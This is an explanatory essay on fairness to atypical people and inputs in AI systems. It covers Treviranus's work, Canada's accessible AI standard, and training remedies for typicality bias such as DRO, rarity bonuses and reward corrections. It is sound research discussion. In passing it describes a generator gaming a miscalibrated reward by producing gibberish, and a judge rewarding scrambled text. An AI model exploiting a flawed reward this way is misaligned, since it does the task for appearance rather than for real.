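Treviranus has spent decades asking people what they need to thrive, and plots their answers in a many-dimensional diagram called the "human starburst". According to *The tyranny of the average* in University Affairs, 80% of the points lie in the central 20% of the space, and the other 20% are spread over the outer 80%. People at the edge are far from one another as well as from the center, so an average for "outliers" may describe few of them. The article doesn't explain how answers become positions, so these figures are better used as an illustration than as a measurement.

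Part of the argument is that people at the edges already have the most difficulty with products and services designed for the majority. They may also reveal faults early. In a *We Count* talk, Treviranus calls people with disabilities the "stress testers" of systems. Treviranus also says that designing for everyone from the start costs less over time, according to the design podcast This is HCD.

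In tests by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, predictions became less accurate as inputs became more atypical. That doesn't make every prediction about an outlier wrong, so *The tyranny of the average* overstates the problem when it calls statistical findings wrong for people at the edges of the data.

Treviranus chaired the committee behind Accessibility Standards Canada's *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), a voluntary national standard. The standard uses "statistical discrimination" to mean the harm that statistical reasoning does to people far from the average. Economists use the term differently, for when employers judge individuals using information about their group. According to the standard, proportional representation in the data can't solve the problem, because people with disabilities would probably still be outliers. Reporting results separately for people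 with disabilities may not be enough either, because they differ so much from one another. Verfassungsblog (2026) quotes a description of disability as the most heterogeneous characteristic that UK equality law protects.

Organizations that follow the standard must report separate results for people with disabilities and choose accuracy measures that capture harm to people who are outliers. They must not base risk assessments only on the majority, and they must work with disability organizations to set thresholds for unacceptable risk. They must also keep a public registry of harms that includes problems affecting only one person. They may not subject people with disabilities to AI-assisted decisions without informed consent and access to an equivalent alternative.

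Fairness to outliers is hard to measure mainly because "outlier" has no fixed boundary and the standard doesn't define it. Suppose an auditor counts someone as an outlier if they are among the most extreme 5% on at least one feature. With one feature, 5% of people are outliers. With 20 independent features, 64% are, so giving priority to outliers means giving priority to most people. Who counts as an outlier also depends on the comparison group. The word "Shepherded" is less unusual in applications to a sheep farm than in job applications generally.

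A slope avoids the boundary problem because it treats typicality as a matter of degree, but it still depends on the reference. The standard partly avoids both problems by giving everyone with a disability the right to an alternative, whether or not their inputs would be atypical for a model. But this right doesn't cover people without a disability, such as a career changer or a writer with an odd style. The alternative can be a decision by a person with relevant expertise. That person may also prefer what is familiar, so an auditor would need to test the human decisions in the same way.

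## How models could be trained to treat atypical inputs fairly

Once an audit has found a penalty, a developer can try to remove it by changing the training data, the reward or the training objective. Researchers have tested most of these remedies on generators, by measuring how varied the output is. More varied output is only indirect evidence of fairness, because these tests rarely compare the scores of equally good typical and unusual items.

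### Raters and comparisons

If raters favor familiar text, a developer could recruit raters with more varied backgrounds. People who speak a dialect are less likely to score it lower for seeming strange. But a wider pool won't correct a preference that nearly everyone shares, and in training the majority's ratings can outweigh those of the raters who differ.

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows that RLHF greatly overrepresents the majority view when people disagree. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B. A reward model fitted to these votes scores A higher by ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. If the base model gives both answers equal probability and the KL weight β is 0.1, the tuned model favors A by odds of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. Answer B then appears less than 2% of the time, although 40% of raters prefer it. The paper proposes separate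 weights for the part of the KL penalty that rewards variety and the part that keeps the model close to the base model. With a weight of 1 on variety, the split in this example would be 60 to 40.

A developer can also control what raters compare. If two answers are equally good and differ only in typicality, the reward model should treat them as a tie:

loss = ½ ln(1 + e^(−d)) + ½ ln(1 + e^d)

Here d is the typical answer's score minus the unusual answer's score. The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when d is zero, and rises to 1.13 when d is 2. As in an audit, the difficulty is finding such pairs.

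*RewardExplainer* (2026) does not need ties because it starts from pairs with a known winner. It trains a model to describe what a reward model favors, picks out features unrelated to quality, and adds them to the rejected answers. The reward model then trains on the altered pairs. To correct a typicality bias, a developer could rewrite the worse answer in smooth, familiar prose. But if the developer rewrites only the worse answers, the reward model can lower its loss by penalizing smooth prose everywhere, so some of the better answers need the same rewrite.

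*Patterning in Practice* (2026) reweights existing comparisons instead. It estimates how extra weight on each comparison would affect the reward model's loss on various tests, chooses weights that should reduce the bias, and retrains the model. This requires no new answers, but it can't do much if the data contains hardly any comparisons in which an unusual answer won.

### More varied examples

More varied examples could limit the narrowing during SFT. For *PRISM* (2026), Xu, Zhu and colleagues collected candidate answers from several models and grouped them by meaning. For each prompt, they repeatedly picked the answer that added the most that the earlier picks had not covered. They also added random noise to the vectors of a few special tokens in the prompt, both during training and in use, so that the model could learn to give different answers for different noise.

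The table shows results for stories by Qwen2.5-7B. Diversity is based on differences in meaning, and both scales run from 0 to 100.

| Training | Diversity | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 30.9 | 43.7 |
| Varied examples, no noise | 40.1 | 41.8 |
| Noise, randomly chosen examples | 36.8 | 42.2 |
| Varied examples and noise | 41.4 | 51.0 |

The varied examples alone produced most of the extra diversity. They lowered quality slightly, though with Llama-3.1-8B they raised it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o judged quality, and a shared bias toward some kinds of machine-written prose could have affected their scores.

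In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) try to preserve the base model's variety. They had a language model tag passages of the pretraining text with features such as topic, location and characters, and trained the base model to write the tags before each passage. In SFT, they tagged the example answers too, but didn't train the model to predict those tags. The model therefore learned to write good answers for given tags, while its choice of tags stayed close to what it had learned in pretraining. In use, the model first writes tags, such as those for a story set in Baghdad, and then writes the story.

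To measure diversity, a judge labeled each story's location, genre and six other attributes, and the researchers calculated how unpredictable the labels were.

| Model size (parameters) | Base model | Ordinary SFT | With annotations | Share of loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 | 73% |
| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 | 56% |
| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 | 85% |

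Accuracy hardly changed. The largest model averaged 62.3% on a set of standard benchmarks, against 62.4% with ordinary SFT. The main drawback is that the method has to begin in pretraining. When the researchers added annotations only from SFT onward, the 1-billion-parameter model scored 7.06, not far above ordinary SFT. Applying the method to an existing model would therefore require expensive further pretraining. The largest model tested also had only 2.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by the standards of late 2026.

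Some of the stories also look weak. In one, a soaring crime rate is followed by "a sudden, alarming decline in the medical field". Because the tags describe content, the method doesn't protect unusual wording or dialect. Topics that are rare in the pretraining text will also stay rare.

### Subtracting typicality from the reward

If a reward model gives a bonus for typical text, the obvious correction is to take the bonus away:

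r′ = r − α ln π_ref

Here π_ref is the base model's probability of the answer and α is the estimated size of the bonus. The example below uses the average log-probability per token, so that long answers don't get a larger correction. In the example, the reward model adds 0.5 × this average to each answer's real usefulness.

| Answer | Log-probability | Usefulness | Reward | Corrected, α = 0.5 | Corrected, α = 1 | Corrected, α = 1.5 |
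|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary joke | −2 | 5 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| Unusual joke | −3 | 5 | 3.5 | 5.0 | 6.5 | 8.0 |
| Gibberish | −8 | 1 | −3.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 9.0 |

With the right α, the two jokes get equal scores again. When α is 1, the correction penalizes the ordinary joke, and when α is above 1.3, gibberish scores higher than both jokes. A generator trained on that reward would learn to write gibberish, because it could always find something less probable to write. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) reduces a similar risk by capping its diversity bonus and giving it only to correct answers.

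The right α is hard to find. The estimate of about 0.6 from human ratings includes any credit annotators gave for clarity, so subtracting all of it would probably overcorrect. Wang and colleagues' similar correction for retrievers overcorrected on some data sets and undercorrected on others. A single α would also work only if the reward model treated all improbable text alike. But reward models already overrate jargon, and this correction would raise its score further.

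An alternative is to stop the reward model from using typicality at all. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) trains a reward model to predict preferences while removing information about a specified attribute from its internal representation. This avoids having to choose α. However, if typical answers in the data are better on average, removing information about typicality will also remove some information about quality.

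There appears to be no published test of the subtraction on a reward model trained on human ratings. The closest is by Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, who worked on problems with checkable answers. A correctness reward has no typicality bias to remove, so here the subtraction pushes the model toward rarer answers than it would otherwise give. At the optimum,

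π* ∝ π_ref^(1 − α/β) × e^(r/β)

where π_ref is now the probability of the whole answer. With α equal to β, equally good answers become equally likely. With α twice as large as β, their order reverses: jokes with base probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% end up at 19%, 32% and 48%.

In the experiments, Gai and colleagues used probabilities from the model being trained instead of the base model. The table shows how a general bonus for varied output changed the chance of solving a problem within eight attempts. Countdown problems require an equation that reaches a target number.

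| Task | Correct solutions per problem | Effect of the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic) | 1.5 | −9.0% |
| Mathematics | 3.7 | −6.0% |
| Countdown-3 | 6.5 | +1.0% |
| Countdown | 15.7 | +3.4% |

The bonus rewards improbable mistakes as well as improbable solutions, so it helps only where there are many solutions to find. Gai and colleagues therefore subtracted the log-probability for correct answers and added it for wrong ones, so that less probable wrong answers lose more points. On mathematics benchmarks, this raised success on the first attempt by 0.2 to 2.9 percentage points over ordinary reinforcement learning, and success within 64 attempts by 0.5 to 6.7 points. The method improved both accuracy and variety, but it depends on knowing which answers are correct.

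### Training for the people a model serves worst

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, which rises only a little when a model does badly on a small group. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) instead considers every reweighting of the data within set limits and minimizes the highest average loss among them. In a simple version, this is the average loss on the fraction of examples the model handles worst, which is the same tail loss that an auditor can measure.

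Suppose a model serves eight typical people and two unusual ones. Model A has a loss of 1 for each typical person and 6 for each unusual one, while model B has losses of 2 and 3. Ordinary training selects A because its average loss is lower (2.0 against 2.2). DRO selects B because its average loss among the worst-served 20% is 3, compared with 6 for A.

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) used a version that ignores losses below a threshold and squares any excess. With a threshold of 2, A's total is 2 × 4² = 32 and B's is 2 × 1² = 2. The paper proved that this kind of training limits the average loss of every group that makes up more than a chosen share of the population, even if nobody knows who belongs to which group.

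"Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization" tested distributionally robust optimization (DRO) on simple autocomplete systems trained on tweets in African American and standard American English. Crowd workers retyped tweets using the systems and rated their satisfaction. In a simulation based on these answers, DRO raised median satisfaction for the African American English tweets from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share of users who would keep using the system from 70% to 85%. Both figures fell slightly for the standard American English tweets. The workers were copying other people's tweets, so African American English speakers writing their own might have reacted differently.

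A later version, group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues published in 2020, minimizes the loss of the worst-served group from a list drawn up in advance. According to *FinRegQA-EU* (2026), it greatly improves accuracy for that group but slightly lowers average accuracy. Someone with a unique combination of traits won't be on the list, however. *TPO* (2026) points out that group DRO also ignores changes within a group, and extends the approach to preference tuning by allowing for changes in the mix of groups, the prompts and people's preferences.

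The main objection to DRO is that it also prioritizes mislabeled data. Suppose one of the eight typical people has a wrong label. Model B predicts the right answer for that person, so its loss is large, while model C has partly memorized the wrong label.

| Model | Seven typical people | Two unusual people | Mislabeled person | Average | Average of worst two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 2 | 3 | 9 | 2.9 | 6 |
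| C | 2.5 | 5 | 4 | 3.15 | 5 |

DRO now picks C, which is worse for everyone whose label is correct, especially the unusual people. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that noisy or malicious data can look like a minority group. They also call their method unsuitable for decisions such as loans and admissions, partly because the people with high losses may not be the ones known to suffer discrimination. The same warning applies to resume screening, which is similar to admissions.

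Recent methods are designed to allow for bad labels. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026), for example, trains on rankings of several answers, on the assumption that some rankings may be wrong. This can help with random errors, but a method that discounts odd rankings may also discount the sincere views of people with unusual tastes.

Labels can also be systematically wrong, as *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes. If raters consistently mark down unusual answers, DRO will make a model reproduce that penalty more faithfully.

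### A bonus for rare proofs

Mathematical proofs in the language Lean don't have this problem, because a program can check every step. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) trained a model to write such proofs by sampling 32 attempts at each theorem and reinforcing the ones that passed. Ordinary training raised the probability of correct proofs that were already likely, but almost never raised the probability of the least likely ones. Those proofs are still useful when the model gets many attempts, because a proof with a probability of 1 in 128 has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 128 attempts.

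Their unlikeliness reward ranks the attempts from most to least probable and gives rarer correct proofs more credit:

reward = correct × [1 − 0.25 × (G − rank) / G]

G is the number of attempts, and "correct" is 1 for a correct proof and 0 for a wrong one. A correct proof gets a reward of about 0.75 if it is the most probable attempt and 1 if it is the least probable. A wrong proof gets 0 however unusual it is, so the model can't gain reward by writing gibberish.

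The table shows how many of 9,600 training theorems each method solved in one pass through the data. An extra update means the model trained twice on each batch of proofs.

| Method | Theorems solved |
|---|---|
| No training | 7,707 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 7,860 |
| Extra update only | 8,008 |
| Unlikeliness reward only | 8,023 |
| Both | 8,065 |

The extra update did almost as well as the reward because, once the likely proofs reach the limit on how much one batch can change their probability, a second update mostly affects the others. But it lengthened each training step from about 190 to 260 seconds, while the reward added no measurable time. The runs with the new reward also used a stronger KL penalty, though in a separate test that penalty alone did not substantially improve on the untrained model. With the unlikeliness reward, the model was slightly less likely to succeed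 when it had only one or two attempts.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes a stronger correction, which divides each reward by the answer's probability. For the model that gives one correct answer 60% of the time and another 30% of the time, a one-point reward becomes 1.7 points for the first and 3.3 for the second, so the rarer answer becomes more common until the two are equally likely. This is dangerous when the checker makes mistakes, because a wrong answer with a probability of one in a million would earn a million points if the checker accepted it.

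### One model with several roles

Most requests have no perfect way to check the answer, so *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) uses a reward model instead. Its method, MoDA, gives one model six numbered roles through instructions such as "You are role 1", and the model answers each prompt once in every role. Each answer earns points for quality. If it is good enough, it also earns points for how much its meaning differs from the most similar answer in the group. The model loses points for tricks such as switching languages or writing at great length. Without a role, it answers normally, so users who want one answer don't have to accept more variety.

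To decide what is good enough, the researchers scored five answers by the original model:

threshold = lowest score + c × (highest score − average score)

If c is 0.5 and the scores are 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, the threshold is 5. If the reward model takes a point off for unusual wording, an unusual answer that deserves 5.5 scores 4.5 and gets no credit for being different. The method therefore inherits any atypicality penalty in the reward model, at least for answers near the threshold.

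The table shows results for Qwen3-8B without a reasoning stage. Diversity is the average distance in meaning between answers, and each task has its own quality scale.

| Task | Diversity before | Diversity after | Quality before | Quality after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoveltyBench (creative prompts) | 0.224 | 0.470 | 4.58 | 5.47 |
| HypoBench (hypotheses) | 0.144 | 0.547 | 4.03 | 3.80 |
| PreScience (research ideas) | 0.155 | 0.176 | 4.25 | 3.96 |

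Quality rose on the creative prompts but fell slightly on both scientific tasks. With reasoning on, diversity on NoveltyBench rose much further, from 0.258 to 0.800, but quality fell from 4.90 to 3.39. The paper also reports that, without reasoning, average accuracy on seven general benchmarks rose from 62.9% to 73.2%. Those tests used the model without roles, so they don't measure whether the more varied answers were good. When the researchers rewarded diversity alone, accuracy with the roles collapsed.

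One printed example suggests that the answers, though more varied after training, are repetitive in a new way. When asked for a well-received book that often appears on lists of top books, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times out of six. After training, the six roles named five other books between them, but four of these had "night" in the title: *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*.

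### Which remedy fits which cause

| Cause | Remedies that fit | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited probabilities | Subtract a typicality term; add unusual text to pretraining | The right α is unknown, and pretraining is expensive |
| Raters' taste | Train on matched pairs as ties | Somebody has to establish that the pairs are equal |
| Shortcuts in labels | Add or upweight counterexamples | The developer has to know the shortcut |
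| Shrinkage | Collect better evidence, for example through exploration bonuses | Some signals stay unreliable |
| Narrow training examples | Use varied examples or annotations | Rare content can stay rare |
| A reward that sharpens the output | Give rare answers a bonus if they are correct | Somebody or something has to check them |

Correcting for the wrong cause can do harm. The strong candidate was estimated at 62, below the cutoff of 70, because their test score was unreliable. An employer who mistook this for a typicality bias might add 12 points to the estimate of every candidate with an unusual background. The strong candidate would then get an interview, but so would people with an expected quality of only 58.

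Distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which doesn't belong to any one row of the table, can help when a model performs poorly on a small group whose labels are accurate. It adds no information about individuals and can't correct wrong labels.

### When nobody can check quality

Of the remedies, the bonus for rare proofs and Gai and colleagues' method show the clearest gains, but both rely on a checker that is almost never wrong. No such checker exists for resumes or jokes, and an imperfect checker makes mistakes most often on unusual items if few of those items are good.

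Suppose a judge accepts 90% of good answers and wrongly accepts 10% of bad ones. Out of 1,000 ordinary answers, 700 are good, so the judge accepts 630 good answers and 30 bad ones. Out of 1,000 very improbable answers, only 50 are good, so it accepts 45 good answers and 95 bad ones. About two thirds of any bonus for rarity would therefore go to bad answers. A real judge could do much worse, as did the one that rated scrambled text as more creative.

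Without a reliable checker, a large bonus for rarity is therefore a bad idea. A small, capped bonus is safer, especially if people regularly read the improbable answers that score highest. A developer can also let the user choose by offering several answers, as Verbalized Sampling does. For human writing, such as an applicant's resume, the base rate may be much better than 5%, because people seldom choose unusual words at random. An employer can also eventually check some of its screener's judgments by interviewing a few unusual candidates the screener would have rejected.
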